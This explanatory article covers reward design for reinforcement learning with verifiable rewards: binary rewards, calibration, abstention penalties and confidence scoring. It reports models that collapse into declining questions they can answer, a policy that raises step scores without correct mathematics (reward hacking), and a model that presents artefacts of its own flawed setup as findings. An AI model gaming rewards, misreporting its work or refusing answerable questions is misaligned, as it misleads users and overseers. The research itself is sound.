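# Grading uncertain and partially correct answers when verifiers only check final results

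## How a right-or-wrong reward works and which answers it cannot tell apart

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models to reason through a problem before answering it. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, programming and factual questions, where a reference answer or a set of tests exists. The model writes a response, a program checks the final result, and the response receives a reward of 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the responses that received 1 more likely.

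School examiners usually grade more finely than a right-or-wrong reward allows. They give marks for method and half marks for half an answer, and they sometimes deduct marks for a wild guess. Researchers are increasingly trying to bring such distinctions into RLVR, but every new reward gives the model something new to exploit.

### One round of training

An outcome verifier is a program that checks only the final result of a response against a reference answer or a set of tests. The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated here as a probability distribution over possible responses.

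In each round, the policy generates several responses to one question, which differ because generation is partly random. Each response contains some reasoning and then a final answer in an agreed place, for instance between two tags. A script extracts the final answer, ignores the rest, and compares the answer with the reference. This comparison can be crude or fairly careful. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) required an exact string match for factual questions, but for mathematics they used a software library that can also accept an equivalent form, such as 1/2 for 0.5. When the answer is code, the verifier runs the program against tests.

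A training algorithm then uses these ones and zeros to update the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and one is correct. The average reward is 0.125, so the correct response has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each of the seven others has 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. (Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.33, which gives +2.65 and −0.38. This changes the size of the update but not the order of the responses.) Every word in a response gets the same advantage, so the update strengthens the whole correct response, including any detours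 in it. Likewise, a response that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same −0.125 as one that is gibberish from the start.

Suppose none of the eight attempts is correct. The average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards give the model nothing to learn from, however close one of the attempts came. Every advantage is also 0 when all eight are correct, but then there is little left to learn.

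*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that if the model solves a question with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses, all of them earn the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, this probability is 34% for a question the model solves one time in eight. It is 92% for a question the model solves one time in a hundred, so the training signal is often lost on the questions where the model has most to learn.

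At least for small models, questions on which no sampled response earns a reward are common. Agrawal and colleagues found that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they made up 45.6% of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 82.9% of the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better, with 41.7% and 79.2% before training. Stronger models would fail less often on these collections, but developers also move to harder questions as models improve, so the problem probably persists. Many training setups also include a penalty that pulls the policy back toward the model it started from. When every response in a group fails, only this penalty changes the policy, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can make the policy drift or even unlearn on hard questions.

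### Seven responses to one problem

Take this word problem:

*A pool holds 60 cubic metres of water. A pump adds 4 cubic metres an hour, and a leak loses 1 cubic metre an hour. The pump draws 2 kilowatts, and electricity costs €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. How many hours does it take to fill the pool, and what does the electricity cost?*

The reference answer is 20 hours and €12, and the verifier requires both numbers. Here are seven responses a model might plausibly write.

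| Kind of response | What it contains | Reward | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | "60 ÷ 4 is 15 hours. The leak adds some, so say 20. Then 20 × 2 × 0.30 = €12." | 1 | The 20 came from nowhere |
| Sound solution | "The pool gains 4 − 1 = 3 an hour, and 60 ÷ 3 = 20 hours. 40 kilowatt-hours cost €12." | 1 | The method would work on other pools |
| Sound method, arithmetic slip | "The pool gains 3 an hour, and 60 ÷ 3 = 30 hours. 60 kilowatt-hours cost €18." | 0 | Only one step is wrong |
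| Half of the answer | "60 ÷ 3 = 20 hours. 20 × 0.30 = €6." | 0 | The time is right |
| Abstention | "I don't know." | 0 | It misleads nobody |
| Conditional answer | "The problem does not give the water already in the pool. If it is *w* cubic metres, filling takes (60 − *w*)/3 hours and costs €0.20 × (60 − *w*)." | 0 | The formula is right for every *w* |
| Stated doubt | "20 hours and €12, but I am only 60% sure, because a leak may speed up as the water rises." | 1 | The 60% and the reason for it |

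If these seven responses formed one training group, the average reward would be 3/7, or 0.43. The three responses with the right numbers would each have an advantage of +0.57, and the other four −0.43. The update would therefore reinforce the lucky guess as much as the sound solution, even though the same approach would fail on almost any other pool. It would also discourage "I don't know" as much as the confident €18, so a model that is unsure of its answer does best to guess.

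The response with the slip and the half answer get the same reward, though a designer might want to treat them quite differently. A scheme that scored each part separately would give the half answer some credit for its one correct number. It would give none to the response with the slip, which has no correct number because the error in its second step carries through everything after it. Crediting that response requires looking at its reasoning. It is also not obvious which of the two deserves more credit. A person who wants to know when to come back and turn off the pump is better served by the half answer, while a teacher would probably prefer the response with the slip.

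The conditional answer is the most awkward case. When *w* is zero, the formula gives 20 hours and €12, so the response contains the reference answer and also covers pools that already hold some water. It is arguably the best of the seven, since the problem doesn't say that the pool starts empty. But the comparison fails because the answer field contains a formula and the reference is a pair of numbers. Over many such groups, a policy would learn to assume an empty pool without stating the assumption.

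The answer with the stated doubt gets a 1 only if the script extracts the two numbers and ignores the rest of the sentence. If the qualification is inside the answer field, a strict comparison may well return 0. When the script works as intended, "60% sure" gets the same reward as "99% sure" or no figure at all. Because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, training on it does nothing to keep that confidence accurate.

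### What happens to confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 60% confidence for each of a thousand answers, about six hundred of them are right.

The usual measure of failure here is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

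$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Its stated confidence is 90% on 60 of them, and 45 of those (75%) are right. Its stated confidence is 50% on the other 40, and 20 of those (50%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, where 0 is a perfect score.

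Damani and colleagues measured how RLVR affects calibration error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs in a third of the examples and both in another third, so the model often had good reason to be uncertain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Accuracy on these sets hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

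On HotpotQA itself, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Accuracy after training was 63.0%, and a model that claimed complete certainty about every answer would have a calibration error of exactly 0.37 at that accuracy. The same calculation gives 0.46 on the other six sets. Damani and colleagues also report that the stated confidences separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. So the model appears to have ended up claiming near-certainty about nearly everything, and its calibration error on HotpotQA improved only because more of its answers were right. This is one fairly small model, and they asked it for a confidence figure only at test time, but the result is what one would expect from a reward that ignores the figure.

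### Why people use it anyway

A reward of 1 or 0 takes very little compute, since the verifier only compares two strings, and GRPO needs neither a separate model to judge responses nor one to predict how well the policy will do. The reward is also hard to dispute. If the reference answer and the response are both 20, nobody has to make a judgment. Giving partial credit to the half answer about the pool requires deciding whether the time should count as much as the cost, and reasonable people may disagree.

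And it works. In the HotpotQA experiment the same crude reward that did nothing for confidence raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems mostly to improve reliability on the first try. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a base model on the same mathematics problems, one by imitation of written solutions and the other by RLVR with a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with one attempt per question, against 36.0% for the imitation model. With 256 attempts per question, where one success was enough, it scored 55.2% against 66.9%. It also solved fewer Minerva questions with 256 attempts than the original base model did. On two of the six problem sets, however, RLVR made more questions solvable than it lost, so it doesn't always narrow the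 range of questions a model can solve.

The best reason for caution about rewards finer than right-or-wrong is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy directly on a reward that combined a model's scores for each step of a solution. The step scores rose but the share of correct final answers stayed flat, because the policy had learned to raise its scores by means other than correct mathematics.

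Right-or-wrong rewards can be hacked too. The lucky guess about the pool is a small example, and a policy can also learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes. But a string comparison gives no extra reward for appealing style or layout, which rules out many ways of hacking it. Finer grading allows some of these, so it is justified only if it recovers enough of the lost information to outweigh the added risk.

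### How much a pass mark hides

Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models tasks from its own daily work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A pass-or-fail grade based on that standard would give all six the same score, hiding any differences in how close they came.

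Epoch had published a finer score for an earlier round in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had one attempt per task, no human help, and about as much context as a new employee would get. The two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%, ahead of the other four. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that this figure is the share of criteria met on a grading rubric. Yet Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. If these models had been trained on those tasks with Epoch's standard as the pass mark, every group of responses might have looked like the eight failures above, with nothing to learn from, even where a response met most of the criteria.

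A score of 65% does not mean that a piece of work is two thirds of the way to being usable, partly because some rubric items are easier than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report like that can meet many rubric items and still be useless, because its main conclusion is an artefact of the output limit.

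The same gap is larger on a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

The finer score separates models that the pass mark cannot tell apart, but it also gives fairly high scores to work that nobody would accept. This is tolerable in an evaluation, because a reader can look at both scores. In training, the policy learns to raise the finer score, and if it is rewarded for each item, it will presumably learn to earn credit for the easy items first.

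### The decisions, in order

Anyone who wants to replace the 1-or-0 reward with something finer has a series of choices to make, and the earlier ones constrain the later ones. In terms of the pool:

1. What does "I don't know" earn compared with a wrong answer? This fixes the distance between a blank and an error, and every partial payment has to fit on the same scale.
2. Should the model state a confidence, and how should the score use it? Declining to answer is already a crude statement of confidence with two levels, so this extends the previous choice.
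3. What is "20 hours, €6" worth, given that one of its two numbers is right?
4. Does the response with the slip earn anything for its correct steps? Paying for them means grading the reasoning as well as the result.
5. Who awards the partial credit? String comparison is no help with reasoning or with most rubrics, so the job usually falls to another language model. The designer then needs to know how accurate that grader is, and whether it stays accurate once a policy trains against it.
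6. How should the verifier treat the formula in *w*, when the reference is a pair of numbers?
7. What should happen to doubt that the model expresses in words, especially in a long answer where some claims are solid and others shaky?
8. Which cheap tricks would raise the score under the finished scheme, and how can one find them before the policy does?

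## Setting the reward for saying "I don't know"

The usual way to make "I don't know" a better choice than a wild guess is to give it a reward between those for a correct answer and a wrong one. The gaps between the three rewards are harder to choose than their order, because they determine how confident the model must be before answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

### From a threshold to a penalty

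Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from giving it. This is above 0 only if $p$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A designer who wants answers only above some threshold $t$ should therefore set

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}, \qquad \text{which makes the expected reward for answering} \quad \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

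C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, long before language models. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward is the special case $t = 0$.

If a model is 60% sure that the pool needs 20 hours and €12, it should answer at $t = 0.5$, where a wrong answer loses 1 point and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 points on average. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the average falls to 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 and the model should decline.

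| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering when 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

Some designers prefer to reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. They give 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from all three values and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-t/(1-t)$, so this is the same rule as the error penalty on a different scale. In GRPO, the subtraction doesn't change any advantage because it lowers the group's average by the same amount. The division changes the size of the update unless the implementation also divides by the group's standard deviation.

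The seven responses about the pool show how the penalty affects training. The verifier marks three right and three wrong, and the seventh is an abstention. With the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention had an advantage of −0.43. At $t = 0.5$ the group's average reward is 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the abstention. At $t = 0.75$ the average is (3 − 9)/7 = −0.86, and the abstention's advantage becomes +0.86. Training encourages abstention whenever the share of right answers among the attempts is below $t$. This includes a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", which gave no training signal under the right-or-wrong reward.

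### The case for stating the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students taking an exam that gives no points for a blank answer. A student who doesn't know the answer does best to write something plausible and preferably specific. Most language model benchmarks are scored the same way. Their argument concerns evaluation as much as training, because developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores. This favors models that guess, even if nobody trains them on the benchmark.

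A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). One of its examples uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declines many and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy places it below o4-mini.

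Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the prompt stated no rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (from 49% to 36% for Grok 4), so a developer who goes by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score under that rule.

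Stating the rule had some effect even without the safeguard. GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether more abstention under a stated rule is evidence that a model is following the rule. The tests covered 12 checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were short and factual, and the prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule.

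At a stated threshold of 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, though a higher threshold should raise abstention.

Raising the threshold had little effect even where abstention started well below 91%. With the same line, four other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and a higher threshold increased this by at most 3.4 points. Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model with fixed beliefs that follows the rule would never decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a stricter one, but the 12 checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst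 did it on 40%. Even when the prompt gave the probability that the model's answer was correct, the threshold barely affected whether it answered. The models seem to have reacted to the mention of abstaining and mostly ignored the threshold.

Evidence on stronger models is mixed. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues' four models did respond to stated penalties, but they were tested on factual recall. Perhaps models can detect that they can't recall a name more easily than they can detect a mistake in a derivation, but nobody has run the comparison needed to settle this.

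Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told the model its payoffs for a correct answer ($\alpha$), a wrong answer ($-\beta$) and abstaining ($\gamma$), and varied each one without training the model. Answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds $(\beta+\gamma)/(\alpha+\beta)$. This threshold is 70% in their standard setting of +1, −1 and +0.4. Increasing the penalty to 100 raises the threshold to 99.4%, but GPT-5 mini abstained on about the same share of the questions it would have got wrong (47%, compared with 48% before). Increasing the payoff for abstaining to 40 had the largest effect, raising that share to 78%. With that payoff a model should never answer, because abstaining earns forty times as much as a correct answer, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

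An announced penalty is therefore a poor substitute for a trained one.

### Training with one fixed penalty

Training with the penalty changes the model even if it can't interpret the rule. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the rule for $t = 0.5$. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on CRAG, a factual benchmark, with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A reward that treated abstentions as errors produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%), and almost eliminated abstention.

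Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. With correct answers fixed at +1 and wrong answers at −1, these rewards correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 for answering.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong | Same, plus half a point per abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
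| 0 | 0.5 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that the neutral reward is best because it gives the highest score for correct minus wrong answers. But that score is the $t = 0.5$ rule, so it favours the model trained on that rule. The last column rescores their figures for a user with a threshold of 0.75, and the model that earned +0.5 for abstaining scores highest. Whether a penalty is good depends on how much harm errors do in use, and no evaluation can choose a penalty without making an assumption about that harm.

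Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty over a wider range. Their first task was Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which every inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth. A small model trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it declined to answer 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones. This is good evidence that the model abstained selectively, since a model that had become more likely to decline regardless of difficulty would decline both kinds about equally.

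The trade-off was worse on the harder problems in MATH. Without a penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it gave one fewer correct answer and about five fewer wrong ones per hundred problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed about 25 more correct answers but only 3.5 more wrong ones. That is still a net gain if a wrong answer really is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but a designer who chose 10 only because it sounded cautious would lose many correct answers for little benefit.

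### One penalty or many

Errors matter more to some users than to others, so it would be convenient to train a single model that adjusts to the penalty stated in the prompt, but so far this has worked badly.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across five models trained separately. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. The changing penalty seems to have acted largely as noise around its average during training.

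Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drew $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, again stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate hardly depended on $t$, and it abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty. One possible reason is that the average penalty for an error, $t/(1-t)$, is infinite under this distribution because of the rare questions with $t$ close to 1. A model that ignores $t$ and responds to the average would then do best to abstain. Dividing by each group's standard deviation would weaken this effect. A designer who varies the threshold would be safer with a bounded version of the rule, such as a reward of $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error.

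Direct instruction helps only partly. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered fewer questions at an unseen threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, though it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding one line that asked for a short reply made it answer 93%.

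When every error in an application does the same known amount of harm, one fixed penalty is the reliable choice. If the harm varies, the application needs either several models or a threshold outside the model. With an outside threshold, the model always answers, an estimator gives the probability that the answer is right, and ordinary code withholds answers whose probability is below $t$. Raising $t$ then can't increase the number of answers, but the estimates still have to be accurate. When Moon calibrated an estimator on trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, a set with many obscure facts, the filtered answers at $t = 0.75$ scored worse than abstaining on every question. Another option is to average the reward over all thresholds, which turns it into a score for stated confidence, discussed in the next section.

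### Collapse into always abstaining

Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model ended up declining every puzzle when the penalty was 20. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% of them by step 300.

For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. At $t = 0.75$, answering everything earns −0.8 per question on average, and declining everything earns 0. The best policy answers only the easy half and earns +0.3. A model that starts out answering everything can greatly improve its reward just by declining more often on all questions, and it may end up declining everything before it learns to tell the two halves apart.

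Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, worked out why it can then get stuck. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question and $v$ the log-odds of answering, which is the quantity that training adjusts. Let $m$ be the expected reward for answering. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty, if there is one, that pulls the model back toward its starting point $v_0$. The combined push on $v$ is

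$$a(1-a)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when the model answers once in a thousand attempts. A model that rarely answers therefore rarely gets the training signal that answering would earn more reward, and the pull toward its old behaviour weakens by the same factor. If each question had its own $v$, training would not push the model to decline easy questions, because $m$ is positive for them. In a real model the questions share parameters, so training the model to decline hard questions also makes it more likely to decline easy ones.

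Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer and had not trained on. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still get right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The collapse looks like progress in the training reward, which rises toward zero as the model stops answering.

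Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another distortion. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one gives a wrong answer. After the division, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 100. A single correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model is in effect training with a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 0.5. A model that is 60% sure then learns to answer even though the designer set $t = 0.75$. Subtracting the group's average without dividing avoids this distortion but doesn't prevent the collapse.

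How often collapse would occur in ordinary training is less clear. In these experiments, the model chose between answering and refusing with its first word, and the researchers built the question mix so that answering everything would lose points. Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL didn't collapse. Its penalty was already 1, so the distortion from dividing by the standard deviation made no difference, and retrieved documents may have made its questions easy enough that answering everything would not lose points. But one of Wei and colleagues' models worked without retrieved documents and still didn't learn to decline every question. Before training, it was right in only about 39% of its attempts on the test questions, and after training it declined about two thirds of the questions.

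The condition is probably common on hard factual questions. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from Artificial Analysis, also uses a penalty of 1, so a model scores below zero when it gives more wrong answers than right ones. Che and colleagues report that at least 33 of more than 36 public frontier models scored below zero on it in 2025. Before training with a penalty, a designer can compute the total reward for answering every training question. If the total is negative, a lower penalty or a larger share of easy questions would make it positive. During training, the number to watch is how often the model declines questions that it gets right when forced to answer.

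### What a blank leaves out

Abstention adds a third category to right and wrong, but it is still a coarse measure of confidence. At $t = 0.75$, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer, and they earn the same reward when they are right. A model that is 74% sure should abstain, as should one that has no idea.

Answering "I don't know" also leaves out any part of the answer the model could have gotten right. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to the pool taking 20 hours to fill and a 60% probability to its figure for the electricity cost. If the two are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting both right. That is below $t = 0.75$, so it should say "I don't know", even though this omits the 20 hours. Under the right-or-wrong reward, "20 hours, €6" earned the same as a blank, but with the penalty it loses 3 points. The formula in *w* also loses 3 points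 if the verifier can't read it, although most people would rank it above a blank.

Kalai and colleagues give a smaller example. A model asked for a person's birthday might know only that it falls in autumn. If the reward has just three values, for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", the model can only invent a date or decline to answer.

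## Scoring the confidence stated with an answer

A model that is unsure about the pool question can answer "20 hours and €12" and add that it is 60% sure, instead of giving a bare answer or leaving a blank. The reader can then decide whether that is good enough. For the stated confidence to be useful, an accurate figure must earn a higher expected reward than one that is too high or too low.

### Why the obvious reward fails

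The obvious scheme adds the model's stated confidence $q$ to its reward when the answer is right and subtracts $q$ when the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is $pq - (1-p)q = (2p-1)q$. When $p$ is above 0.5, this grows with $q$, so a model that is 60% sure maximizes its average reward by stating 100% confidence. When $p$ is below 0.5, the model maximizes it by stating 0%.

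In *ConfClip*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a reward of this form to improve accuracy, but measured confidence by the average probability of the words in the response instead of a stated figure. Training quickly collapsed into wrong answers with very low confidence. They attribute this to the comparison within groups, because when most responses to a question are wrong, the least confident errors score above the group's average and training reinforces them. Restricting the confidence factor to between 0.8 and 1 prevented the collapse, but also removed most of the difference in reward between confident and doubtful answers.

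Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a reward, the Brier score is $-(q-a)^2$, and its average is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$. The logarithmic score, which gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper. Its penalty for false certainty is unbounded, while the Brier score never deducts more than 1 point.

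A proper score works badly as the only training reward. A forecaster that states the true probability $p$ that its answer is right earns an average Brier reward of $-p(1-p)$. This reaches its maximum of 0 when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

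### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' remedy, which they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds back the point for a right answer:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2, \qquad \text{with average} \quad p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

A model still does best by stating $q = p$, which earns it $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, an answer that is more likely to be correct earns more on average, and a hopeless attempt earns no less than a deliberate failure.

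Here is what the response about the pool earns if the model really has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

This reward can now distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution. A correct guess stated with 20% confidence receives 0.36, while a sound solution stated with 95% confidence receives 0.9975. A correct guess stated with 95% confidence also receives 0.9975, but using the same trick at that confidence loses 0.90 on each of the many pools where it fails.

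Averaging the threshold rule for abstention over all thresholds also gives the RLCR reward. In the bounded version, a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and an error 0. If $t$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model counts as answering whenever $q$ exceeds $t$, a right answer earns $q + (1-q^2)/2$ on average and a wrong one earns $(1-q^2)/2$. Doubling both and subtracting 1 gives $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which are the RLCR rewards. The designer therefore doesn't need to fix a threshold in advance, and each user can apply one to the stated confidence afterwards.

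A designer who wants to keep "I don't know" as a separate option, and wants the model to choose it when $p$ is below $t$, needs to set its reward to $t^2$. An honest answer now earns $p^2$, so a reward of $t$ would make the model abstain below $p = \sqrt{t}$ instead.

### How well it works

Damani and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the right-or-wrong reward and with RLCR, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics.

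| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, right-or-wrong | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, right-or-wrong | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

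Calibration improved everywhere with little or no loss of accuracy, but an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. A different 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, improved about as much on HotpotQA (from 0.38 to 0.09), but the newer Qwen3-8B improved only from 0.36 to 0.23.

The calibration error of 0.03 is also less impressive than it looks. A model that answered 62.1% of the questions correctly and said "62%" every time would have a calibration error of 0, but users couldn't use its stated confidence to tell which answers were more likely to be right. Its average squared error would be 0.621 × 0.379 = 0.235, and RLCR's was only slightly better at 0.21. Another measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 50% with the right-or-wrong reward, no better than guessing, and 69% with RLCR.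 The RLCR model's stated confidence did vary, mostly between 40% and 80%, so it learned more than its average accuracy, but perhaps not much more.

The obvious alternative to RLCR is to have a second model read the finished response and estimate whether it is right. Damani and colleagues trained one of the same size, and it was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets. In mathematics it matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). RLCR's main advantage is that it needs only one model.

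The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its responses shrank from 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to write such an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

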